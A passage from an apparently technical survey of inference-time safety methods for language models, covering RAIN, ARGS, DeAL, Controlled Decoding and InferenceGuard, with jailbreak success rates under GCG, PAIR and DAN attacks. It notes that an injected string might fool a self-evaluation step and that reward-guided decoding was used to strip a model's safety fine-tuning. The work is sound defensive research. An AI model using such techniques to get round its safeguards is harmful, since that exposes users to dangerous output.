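The sibling's visit count also rises by γ × s, where s is the similarity. The experiments set γ to 0.2, so at a similarity of 0.5 the score counts as a tenth of a visit. A score of −1 would then lower the value of a sibling with one visit from +1 to (1 − 0.1) ÷ 1.1 = 0.82. A sibling with no visits has no earlier score to average with, so the formula would give it the full −1 however weak the similarity. Li and colleagues' own example gives −0.5 in such a case, so anyone reimplementing RAIN has to choose between the formula and the example.

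The other feature adds a branch when all the branches at a fork have low values and similar meanings. The system samples the new branch from the model, which lets the search try another continuation when the first few samples all begin a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see how much each one contributes. They used LLaMA-2-chat 13B under an attack that adds an optimised string to each prompt. The attack success rate was 19% with the full system, 22% without the similarity updates, 25% when they also removed the extra branches, and 27% when they also set c to zero. The small effect of c makes sense, because even without a bonus the search leaves a branch with a value of −1 for an untried one at 0. The three features together account for 8 points, but the ablation has no figure for plain generation, so it can't show how much the basic search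 contributes.

### Results on sensitive questions

The main safety test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of sensitive questions that may draw harmful responses. GPT-4 judged the answers. For three models, Li and colleagues also generated 500 ordinary responses to each question and had the model itself choose the best. The table gives harmlessness rates.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
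|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Best of 500, self-chosen | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

RAIN cut the share of harmful responses from 17.8% to 3.0% for LLaMA 30B, but only from 35.6% to 30.7% for LLaMA 7B. It made little difference for two smaller models, GPT-neo 1.3B and 2.7B. Helpfulness ratings held steady for the larger models and fell slightly for the smaller ones.

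In one published example, a user asked how to crash a plane into the Willis Tower. The model gave advice about flying lessons and route planning without RAIN, but refused in one sentence with it. RAIN sometimes led the model to offer an alternative instead of a simple refusal. When asked for the best way to hack someone's computer, the model with RAIN advised against it and suggested that a user worried about the security of someone's computer contact that person directly.

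Ten human evaluators found a seven-point gain on LLaMA-2 13B, which supports GPT-4's judgments. The evaluators saw the responses in shuffled order, but they could not ask the system follow-up questions because the researchers had generated the responses in advance.

### Why 500 samples did worse

Li and colleagues attribute the weak result of the 500 samples to the enormous number of possible texts, which makes random generation an inefficient way to find a good one. Poor selection seems a more likely cause. Even if 99% of responses to a question were harmful, 500 independent samples would include at least one harmless response more than 99% of the time. LLaMA 30B therefore almost certainly wrote a harmless response to nearly every question, but often failed to choose it. If it used the same score of −1, 0 or +1, many of the 500 responses would also have tied for the highest score.

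RAIN relies on the same model's judgment but averages scores over several related continuations before committing to a few tokens, so one mistaken score has less influence. The experiment therefore shows only that search made better use of a weak judge. Some later comparisons contradict the broader claim that search is generally better than sampling.

### Attack strings

Li and colleagues also tested RAIN on Vicuna, a family of chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA on ChatGPT data. They took harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack, which optimises its strings using a model's gradients. In the tailored version, they optimised a new string for each model and each request, over 100 steps. In the shared version, they optimised a single string on Vicuna 7B and 13B and used it on all three models.

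| Attack success rate | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored string, plain generation | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Tailored string, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Shared string, plain generation | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Shared string, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The benefit again grew with model size. Under tailored attacks, RAIN lowered the attack success rate by 14 percentage points for the 7B model and by 75 for the 33B model. Only the shared-string results for Vicuna 33B measure transfer to an unfamiliar model, because the other two models were used to produce the string.

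All of these attacks were static. The researchers optimised the strings against plain generation, then replayed them against RAIN, and they say they do not claim robustness against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The self-evaluation step is an obvious target for such an attacker because its prompt contains the conversation. A string in the user's message could perhaps also push the model towards answering "harmless", and the search would then steer towards harmful text.

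### A comparison with fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared RAIN with two fine-tuning methods, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces human judgments with a model's. They tested all three on LLaMA 30B, again using the Helpful and Harmless questions. Both fine-tuning methods improved harmlessness through supervised fine-tuning and then further through reinforcement learning. RAIN's harmlessness rate was comparable to theirs or slightly better, and it used no training data.

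This is thin evidence that search can replace fine-tuning. The comparison covers one model without prior safety training, one dataset and one outcome, harmlessness. It includes no attacks and does not compare helpfulness. The same team also trained the fine-tuned versions, and reinforcement learning results depend heavily on data quality and on settings such as the learning rate. RAIN can also run on models that have already been fine-tuned, as it did with Vicuna and LLaMA-2-chat.

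### What the search costs

On the Helpful and Harmless questions, generation with RAIN took 4.36 times as long as plain generation for LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times as long for LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times as long for LLaMA-2 70B. Drawing 500 samples took 500 times as long. Li and colleagues also report that RAIN needs no more memory than plain generation, whereas RLHF training requires several large models at once.

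Li and colleagues give no times for models below 30 billion parameters, but they say in the notes to their code that the overhead is smaller for larger, safer models. The stopping rule may explain this, since a safe model quickly produces a branch that passes the threshold, while a less safe one keeps searching up to the maximum number of rounds. The overhead is therefore probably larger for small models, which also gain the least. It is probably larger under attack too, but the published times cover only ordinary sensitive questions.

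Fine-tuning a model on RAIN's outputs is one way to avoid the repeated computation, but Li and colleagues leave this for future work. *STAIR* (2025) later built training data with its own self-scored tree search.

### How well a model judges itself

RAIN has no outside source of information about harm, so it depends on the model's own judgment. Li and colleagues compared the models' self-evaluations with GPT-4's labels:

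| Model | Self-evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% |
| LLaMA 13B | 60% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% |
| LLaMA 65B | 84% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 98% |

The RAIN paper argues that any accuracy above random guessing can help, because the search combines many scores. This is true in principle, but the benefit varies a lot with accuracy. If errors were independent, a majority of five judgments at 81% accuracy would be right about 95% of the time, while a majority of 101 judgments at 52% accuracy would be right only about 66% of the time. In practice, errors are not independent, because the same model judges closely related texts and is likely to repeat its mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove these shared errors.

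The accuracy figures also need a baseline, but Li and colleagues don't report what share of the judged responses were harmful. If that share was similar to the one in plain generation, about 82% of LLaMA 30B's responses would have been harmless, and a judge that always answered "harmless" would have matched its 81% accuracy. LLaMA-2 70B's 98% accuracy is harder to explain this way.

Judging is harder early in a search, when the model has to score fragments such as "To rob", which could still lead to a harmless sentence. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) compares ways of scoring partial responses with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In that comparison, RAIN's self-scoring was less accurate than an ordinary reward model applied to text that ended at a natural break in meaning.

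Newer chat models, even small ones, can benefit more from self-evaluation. Shen, Lv and colleagues tested Self-Exam, a simpler defence in which a model re-examines its own output without a tree search, in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026). The table gives attack success rates without and with Self-Exam. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

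| Model | GCG string | PAIR | Forced harmful opening, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% → 12% | 76% → 14% | 66.7% → 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 10% → 8% | 50.0% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 26% → 8% | 2.7% → 0.9% |

For Vicuna 7B, Self-Exam stopped most of the GCG attacks, while RAIN lowered their success rate only from 86% to 72%. The two experiments used different attack settings and judges, which may explain some of the gap. The results still suggest that a small chat model can recognise much of its own harmful output, perhaps more easily once the response is long enough to judge.

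Self-Exam still let through more than a quarter of the forced openings on Vicuna and Llama. It also raised Vicuna's error rate on XSTest from 14.0% to 18.7% and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 21.5% to 17.3%. Shen and colleagues conclude that self-reflection is unreliable in weakly aligned models, and that strongly aligned ones such as Qwen3 leave little room for improvement. A method like RAIN therefore needs a model that can recognise harm but still often produces it, and safety training tends to reduce harmful output directly.

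Self-evaluation can be slow even without a tree search. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, reports that self-evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest latency of the defences compared across the attacks tested.

### Later tests of RAIN

Two later papers ran RAIN as a baseline on newer or different models, with very different results. *Cascade Reward Sampling* tested two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4o to judge responses to 520 AdvBench requests and 200 requests from the Safe RLHF data. RAIN lowered the LLaMA model's attack success rate from 100% to 95% on AdvBench and from 96% to 95% on the Safe RLHF requests. With RAIN, Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 71% to 68% on AdvBench but rose from 85% to 89% on the Safe RLHF requests.

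These requests contained no attack strings, so RAIN failed on what should have been the easier task. We would expect this from a model of this size, because its self-evaluation is near random. The other methods did little better. Versions of the LLaMA model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning or DPO still complied with 94% to 95% of the AdvBench requests, and best-of-N sampling gave 95%. The training and reward models in this experiment were general ones for helpfulness and harmlessness.

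The more favourable test used a much larger model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, ran RAIN on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with nine sets of harmful prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. The average attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 8.3%. The rate of refusals on harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 1.1%, which is low for a safety method. The gains were concentrated in a few attacks:

| Attack on Qwen2.5-72B | Plain generation | RAIN |
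|---|---|---|
| Automated random search over prompts | 83.0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 11.0% |
| Requests hidden in code or ciphers | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| Role-play prompts ("DAN") | 42.8% | 39.7% |
| Direct harmful requests | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Random search and PAIR together account for about 85% of the fall in the average. RAIN made almost no difference against the DAN prompts, which ask the model to play a character without the usual rules. This may be because the role-play framing also affects how the model judges its own response. As in the original experiments, the attacks were prepared prompts that did not adapt to RAIN.

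A much simpler defence did nearly as well as RAIN in the same test. Adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions cut the average attack success rate to 9.7%, with the same 1.1% refusal rate on harmless prompts. So a few extra sentences in the prompt gave most of RAIN's benefit on a large model that already had safety training.

Yin and colleagues timed ten prompts three times each and measured only 24% extra time for RAIN, whereas Li and colleagues' ratios imply 278% to 336%. Qwen2.5-72B is safer than the 2023 models and may satisfy the stopping rule sooner, but 24% is hard to reconcile with a full tree search that runs several self-evaluations before each commitment. Yin and colleagues' implementation may have used less computation than the original, in which case the original's safety results might not apply to it.

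Later designs keep the idea of rewinding but use it less often. *CARE* (2025) checks the text as it is generated, rolls back only when it detects a problem, and then changes how the model continues. In one experiment, a decoding method that intervened throughout the response at full strength cut the harmful response rate to 6.55%, but its quality score fell to 0.01. When the same method intervened only after the system detected a problem and rolled back, the harmful response rate was 4.57% and the quality score was 49.63.

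## ARGS, DeAL and Controlled Decoding: three ways to score an unfinished response

RAIN has a language model judge fragments of its own text, but small models did little better than guessing. ARGS, DeAL and Controlled Decoding use a separately trained scorer instead. ARGS applies the scorer directly to the unfinished text, DeAL writes a trial continuation and scores that, and Controlled Decoding trains a model to predict the final score from the unfinished text.

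### From complete responses to single tokens

The exact rule for a single token, given earlier, follows from the ideal probabilities of complete responses. The probability of the next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix.

Let A(prefix) be the average of exp(score ÷ β) over every way the reference model could finish the prefix, weighted by how likely each continuation is. Adding up the ideal probabilities of all responses that share a prefix gives:

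ideal probability of the prefix = reference probability of the prefix × A(prefix) ÷ Z

The same formula holds for the prefix with one more token attached. Dividing the second by the first cancels Z and the reference probability of the prefix, which leaves:

new probability of a token = old probability × A(prefix + token) ÷ A(prefix)

A(prefix) is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The correct weight for a token is therefore A(prefix + token), an average over everything that could follow it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) do the same division in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* and note that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and ten tokens left, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ continuations.

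Sampling a few continuations gives a poor estimate when the steering is strong. With β = 0.1 (w = 10), a one-in-a-thousand harmless continuation would dominate the average, and ten samples would usually miss it.

### How a prefix score can pick the wrong token

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The reference model begins its response with "Sure" or "Bombs", each with probability 0.5, and finishes it in one more step. After "Sure", it gives instructions with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1. After "Bombs", it warns the user ("Bombs are illegal to make") with probability 0.9 and gives instructions with probability 0.1. Harmful responses score −1, harmless ones score +1, and β is 1.

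A scorer given only the first word might give the friendly "Sure" +0.5 and the alarming "Bombs" −0.5. Reweighting with these scores raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.50 to 0.73. The exact rule lowers it to 0.20, because A is 0.60 for "Sure" and 2.48 for "Bombs".

The second step completes the response, so an accurate scorer can reweight correctly in both cases. Even so, the prefix scores reduce the chance of a harmful response only from the reference model's 50% to 41%, while the exact rule reduces it to 12%.

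The next table shows the three approximations applied to the same example. The exact rule's entries are β × log A, which puts them on the same scale as the other scores.

| Basis of the score | "Sure" | "Bombs" | New probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefix itself (ARGS) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| The most likely continuation (DeAL) | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| The average continuation (Controlled Decoding) | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
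| Exact rule | −0.51 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The ARGS scores are invented, and a real reward model might do better. The DeAL and Controlled Decoding scores both go in the right direction here, but each method can be wrong in other cases.

### ARGS: scoring the prefix as it stands

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, at every token:

1. Take the k tokens that the reference model considers most likely.
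2. Attach each one to the prefix and run the reward model on the result.
3. Add w × reward to the language model's own score for the token.
4. Choose the token with the highest total, or sample among the k candidates according to their totals.

When the language model's score is a log-probability, the third step applies the exponential reweighting rule to only the k candidates. Each token requires k reward-model calls, so a 128-token response with k = 10 takes up to 1,280 calls, although the calls for one token can run in parallel.

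The main experiment used a LLaMA-7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Their reward model picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy search on 64.33% of 300 prompts. Average reward rose by up to 19.56%.

The reward figure is weak evidence because the same reward model guided the search and measured the result. The percentage is also arbitrary, since preference training determines only the differences between rewards, not where zero lies. The GPT-4 result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Greedy search tended to produce repetitive text, and in one example its output included three questions about how many strings of Christmas lights the user wanted to connect. Against ordinary top-k sampling, ARGS won or tied only 54.33%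 of the time, so if enough of those results were ties, it lost more often than it won. Khanov and colleagues didn't report a separate harmlessness rate.

The ARGS paper also compares the method with fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. Average reward was 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and 5.65 for DPO. On a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy search to write a response.

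As w increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward and makes the whole response worse, as in the bomb example. The best weight also varies by task. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which still uses ARGS as a baseline, sets w to 0.5 for the safety benchmarks HEx-PHI and XSTest and to 1.0 for the Helpful and Harmless data.

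### What a reward model learns about partial text

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give any score to an unfinished one, because its training objective compares only complete responses. In their extreme case, the reward model fits the training data perfectly but gives every unfinished response a score of zero, so ARGS would get no guidance from it until the last token.

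The theorem describes what training permits. In practice, reward models are neural networks that process similar texts in similar ways, so their prefix scores usually carry some information. However, *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that for responses longer than 128 tokens, the reward for the first third had little correlation with the final reward, even when the cut came at a natural break in meaning.

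To fix the problem, Rashid and colleagues trained the reward model on prefixes as well. Their method, PARGS, cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length, trains the reward model to score the start of the preferred response higher, and repeats this for a sample of lengths. At generation time PARGS works like ARGS, with k reward-model calls per token, except that it normally samples the token instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

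This assumes that the start of a better response is also better. Two responses to the bomb question could share their first twenty words and differ only in the last sentence, and the training data would still label one of the identical openings as better. With enough data these labels average out, and the gap between two openings' scores then reflects how often responses with the first opening beat responses with the second.

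PARGS also doesn't reproduce any single fine-tuned model. Rashid and colleagues show that its token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of two different RLHF solutions, one for prefixes that include the new token and one for prefixes that stop just before it. They accept this to avoid summing over continuations.

They tested PARGS on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT2-large, and on Helpful and Harmless dialogue with Llama-2-7B. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored 100 outputs per method:

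| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries. In dialogue, PARGS and ARGS differed by 0.09, about half the standard error of either figure, and best-of-10 did far better than both. However, PARGS added only an estimated 47% to the computation there, compared with 900% for best-of-10, because the reward model it called ten times per token was about a twentieth of the size of the language model. With GPT2-large, where the two models were closer in size, PARGS added about 430%.

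### DeAL: writing a trial continuation first

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, avoid scoring very short fragments by extending them. For each of the k most likely tokens, the system writes a continuation of up to l tokens, always taking the most probable next one. A scorer rates the extended text, and the system chooses the token with the highest total:

total = log-probability of the response so far, including the token + w × score of the extended text

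The system then discards the trial text and repeats the process for the next token. The scorer can be a trained reward model or a simple program, such as a check that a summary has at most ten words. In a test that required certain keywords, k was 10 and l was 32, so each token takes up to 320 extra language-model steps and ten scorer calls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this slows generation and suggest generating the trial text with a model that uses less compute.

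Scoring a token by a single continuation can also be misleading. If a token leads to harmless text 51% of the time and harmful text 49% of the time, the most likely continuation may look safe. DeAL would then score that token as highly as one that never leads to harm. Harmful text that appears after the look-ahead window ends doesn't affect the score either.

For the safety tests, the researchers trained three small reward models, each with 125 million parameters, on the Helpful and Harmless data: one on the harmlessness examples, one on the helpfulness examples and one on both. They used these to guide MPT-7B-Instruct. Human annotators labelled the responses, including those to HarmfulQ, a set of only malicious questions.

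| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH data | Helpful, HH data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Beam search, final choice by harmlessness | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| DeAL, harmlessness model | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness model | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

With the harmlessness model, DeAL removed every harmful response to HarmfulQ but made the language model less helpful on ordinary questions. The helpfulness model had the opposite effect, and the joint model gave the best balance. Adding the separate harmlessness and helpfulness models' scores with equal weights worked less well, at 77% harmless on HarmfulQ and 48% helpful.

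The beam search baseline used the same harmlessness model, but only to choose among finished responses. It raised helpfulness from 33% to 53% but left harmlessness close to that of plain generation. Huang and colleagues conclude that good candidates are harder to find late in generation. Beam search also tends to produce near-identical candidates, so independent samples would have been a stronger baseline.

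All the rates in the table are rounded multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each test used about 30 prompts. Even if a method produced no harmful responses to 30 prompts, its true harmful rate could still be as high as about 10%.

DeAL also helped when the prompt supplied the start of the response. When the researchers added "Assistant: To do that," to the end of each HarmfulQ question, 17% of ordinary responses were harmless. Safety instructions raised this to only 20%, while DeAL raised it to 73%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a preliminary test against a weak attack.

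A further comparison used Dolly-v2-3B and the joint reward model:

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Helpful, HH data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 33% | 43% |
| RLHF | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF and DeAL | 93% | 70% |

The two methods were equally harmless, RLHF was more helpful, and combining them worked best. Generation-time control can also undo safety training. Huang and colleagues used a reward model this way to bypass a Dolly model's safety fine-tuning, and succeeded in all four examples they tried. Anyone with full access to a model's token probabilities could do the same.

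### Controlled Decoding: learning to predict the outcome

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, do the look-ahead during training. They train a value function, which they call a prefix scorer, to predict the average final reward if the reference model finished the response on its own. At each token, the system then solves this problem:

maximise: w × expected gain in value − KL divergence from the reference model

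The solution is the familiar exponential rule for reweighting tokens, with the value function supplying the safety estimate.

This is optimal for a system that adjusts one token and leaves the rest to the reference model. In practice the system also adjusts later tokens, so the value function gives too low a score to prefixes that those adjustments could still turn into safe responses, such as "Sure" in the bomb example.

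Controlled Decoding trains its value function in two ways. CD-FUDGE, based on the earlier method FUDGE, samples complete responses from the reference model, scores each one and uses that score as the target for every prefix of the response. For the prefix "Sure", the target would be −1 nine times in ten and +1 once, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, −0.8.

CD-Q trains its value estimate for a finished response to match the response's reward, and its estimate for any shorter prefix to match the average estimate one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. It can learn from existing responses without new samples, but it needs the reference model's probabilities during training.

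Here too, the system can apply the value function token by token or in blocks. Working token by token takes one value-function call per token if the function scores the whole vocabulary at once. When working in blocks, the system draws K continuations of M tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. With K = 6 and M = 32, it generates six tokens for every one it keeps and calls the value function six times per block. Best-of-N generates as much text for the same number of candidates, but the block version can show the user the first 32 tokens before it has written the rest.

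In Controlled Decoding's best-known result, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates per block matched best-of-50. That experiment rewarded long responses and did not test safety. Controlled Decoding used length as the reward because it can be measured without error. All the paper's main experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model.

When a larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control did little better than the baselines. Blockwise control did much better but did not match best-of-N. Larger blocks worked better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. The value functions were probably part of the problem. Given pairs of complete responses from the test set, they scored the preferred one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that supplied their training targets. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noisy training data and call for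 better ways to train value functions.

A value function trained for one PaLM 2 model also worked on a larger one without retraining, and blockwise control on the larger model performed about as well as best-of-N. With eight candidates, blockwise control combined with DPO balanced quality and divergence about as well as blockwise control alone did with 32.

Later comparisons have ranked Controlled Decoding differently. It had the lowest reward of the guided methods in Rashid and colleagues' table. Chittepu and colleagues found it the most harmless of the token-level methods, ahead of ARGS and PARGS, although all three were less helpful than a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The two teams tested different versions of the method. Rashid and colleagues used CD-FUDGE, while Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version of CD-Q because they found no public code.

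### The average outcome or the best one

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to averaging rewards over the reference model's continuations. In their example, one prefix leads equally often to a reward of 6 and a reward of −6, so its average is 0, while another always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled Decoding gives the second prefix a higher score, which rules out the best response, the one with a reward of 6. They argue that a value function should not depend on the reference model, because that is the model the system is meant to improve.

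PARGS has a related fault. Suppose the best response shares its opening with two bad ones. If the bad ones appear in more of the preference comparisons, that opening occurs mostly in rejected responses and gets a low score.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on how strongly the system steers later tokens. Under the exact rule with β = 1, the risky prefix scores 5.3, which is higher than the alternative's 4. With β = 10, the steering is too weak to avoid the bad ending reliably, so the score falls to 1.7. The preferred prefix changes at a β of about 3. The correct score therefore moves from the best outcome to the average as steering goes from very strong to very weak.

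Rashid and colleagues score an unfinished response by the best complete response it can lead to. Their system, FaRMA, trains a reward model by alternating between two objectives. One is ordinary preference training on complete responses. The other trains the score of a prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, so the score of the best ending passes back to earlier prefixes. In the ideal case, no prefix can outscore one that leads to the best response.

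This choice is risky for safety. In the bomb example, both "Sure" and "Bombs" can lead to a harmless response, so both would score +1 and "Sure" would keep its probability of 0.50. The system would then depend entirely on later tokens to avoid the instructions, which the reference model gives with 90% probability after "Sure".

FaRMA is faster whether or not this argument holds, because its reward model scores every token in the vocabulary at once. It therefore needs one call per generated token, whatever the value of k. The table shows calls per response, total time for 100 Reddit summaries and average reward, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the language model.

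| Method | Language model calls | Scorer calls | Minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |
| PPO | – | – | 2 | 2.05 |

In this experiment, ARGS took 16 times as long as plain sampling, compared with 1.9 times as long as greedy search in its original test. The reward model here was as large as the language model. This version of Controlled Decoding also scored ten candidates separately, so it needed ten calls per token instead of one.

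FaRMA matched the fine-tuned models on summaries but took two and a half times as long to generate them. On Helpful and Harmless dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it scored 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS and 1.92 for PPO, but with only 50 samples the standard errors were about 0.2. Rashid and colleagues didn't measure harmlessness separately, so the best-outcome rule's effect on safety remains untested.

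### Weak-to-strong search: a score from two small models

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores partial responses without training a reward model or a value function. It uses two versions of a small language model, one from before preference training and one from after. The score is the partial response's log-probability under the later version minus its log-probability under the earlier one, so text that preference training made more likely gets a positive score.

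The derivation at the start of this section explains why this works for unfinished text. If the tuned model were the exact solution, its probability for a prefix divided by the untuned model's would be A(prefix) ÷ Z. The difference in log-probabilities would then contain exactly the look-ahead average that the other methods approximate. But real fine-tuning doesn't reach the exact solution, and the average covers the small model's continuations, which may differ from the large model's.

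The search works on chunks of text:

1. Keep W partial responses.
2. Sample K continuations of L tokens for each one from the large model.
3. Score all W × K results with the two small models and keep the best W.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then return the highest-scoring one.

With W = 4 and K = 4, the large model generates 16 tokens for every token of the final response, and both small models must process each new chunk. The search never changes the large model's probabilities, so it works when the models have different vocabularies, and even when the large model is available only through an online service.

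On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, guidance from two 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned small model won only about 10% of the time on its own, so a weak model can usefully guide a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues did not test safety.

The best settings varied by task. Keeping one partial response and sampling 16 continuations worked best for writing positive film reviews. For summaries, keeping eight partial responses and sampling two continuations of each worked better, perhaps because the search was less likely to commit to a poor start.

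### Where in the response to search

The methods so far put the same effort into every token or block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) puts more into the opening because it has so much influence on the rest of the response. With 12 samples for four blocks, a uniform search draws three for each, while the adaptive search might draw six for the first block, then three, two and one. A reward model picks the best candidate for each block.

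They compared the adaptive search with best-of-30 at what they describe as equal computation. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's responses to HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, were better than those from plain generation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive search beat plain generation 89.4% of the time, and best-of-30 did so 75.4% of the time. For a version of the model already trained with DPO, the figures were 84.5% and 76.9%. These are preferences between pairs of responses, so they don't show what share of the responses was harmless.

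A test with beam search isolates the effect of the schedule. On Helpful and Harmless prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 82.2% when the search was widest at the start, 78.5% when it was uniform and 75.3% when it was widest at the end.

The evidence on why this works is mixed. In a sample of 50 prompts, the variance of the reward scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. Quamar and colleagues take this to mean that responses differ most in their openings, so extra samples are most useful there. But some of the variance could come from the reward model's errors on short text. Quamar and colleagues also found that the correlation between partial and final rewards rose from block to block. This is more encouraging than the result in *TreeBoN*, but it means the scores are least reliable in the first block, where the schedule depends on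 them most.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach. A gate determines at each token whether to apply the value function or let the reference model continue unaided. The idea is that only a few tokens have much effect on the final reward, and they can occur anywhere in the response. This could matter for safety because, as Lyu and colleagues found, a response can turn harmful even after a long refusal. If that happens in the last block, a schedule that draws only one sample there has no alternative to choose, whereas a gate could still apply the value function if it detected the turn.

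## InferenceGuard: search with a safety budget and a formal guarantee

ARGS, DeAL and Controlled Decoding all steer towards a high score, so enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm. InferenceGuard gives each response a fixed allowance of harm and heavily penalises any response that uses it up. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible strategy for this problem never exceeds the allowance. The working system only approximates that strategy, and on a model with little safety training, about 9% of its responses exceeded the allowance. These results date from February 2025, and a journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, followed in 2026.

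### Generation as a constrained decision process

Ji and colleagues describe text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prefix, and each action only adds the chosen next token to it. The task cost is the negative of the reward and arises only when the response ends. The safety cost can arise at any token, which lets the system detect a harmful response before it is complete.

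The usual formulation, as in Safe RLHF, limits only the average total safety cost. Ji and colleagues require the total to stay within a limit, d, for every response the system could produce. They take this stricter requirement from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for general reinforcement learning. *Sauté RL* gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of meeting the safety limits may not be enough.

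Ji and colleagues avoid λ, Safe RLHF's adjustable weight on harm, because the standard algorithms for setting it require training the language model. They also consider it hard to find a value that keeps every response within the limit without giving up reward.

### Drawing down a budget of 10

The alternative, which Sootla and colleagues developed, is to keep a running balance. Each response starts with a budget of d, and every token's safety cost comes out of it:

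remaining budget = (previous budget − safety cost of the new token) ÷ γ

The discount γ is 0.999 in the experiments, so harm at the 128th token counts about 88% as much as harm at the start. While the balance is positive, the system scores a response by its task cost as usual. Once the balance reaches zero, the cost becomes infinite in the theory and a large number n in practice.

Suppose a user asks whether it is legal to sell counterfeit goods, and the system compares three responses of four blocks each. One explains the legal risks, one drifts into advice on avoiding the police, and one is a bare refusal. Each block's entry shows its cost and the remaining budget. The numbers are invented and leave out the discount.

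| | Explains the risks | Advises on evasion | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 → 9 left | 4 → 6 left | 0 → 10 left |
| Block 2 | 2 → 7 left | 3 → 3 left | 0 → 10 left |
| Block 3 | 1 → 6 left | 5 → −2 left | 0 → 10 left |
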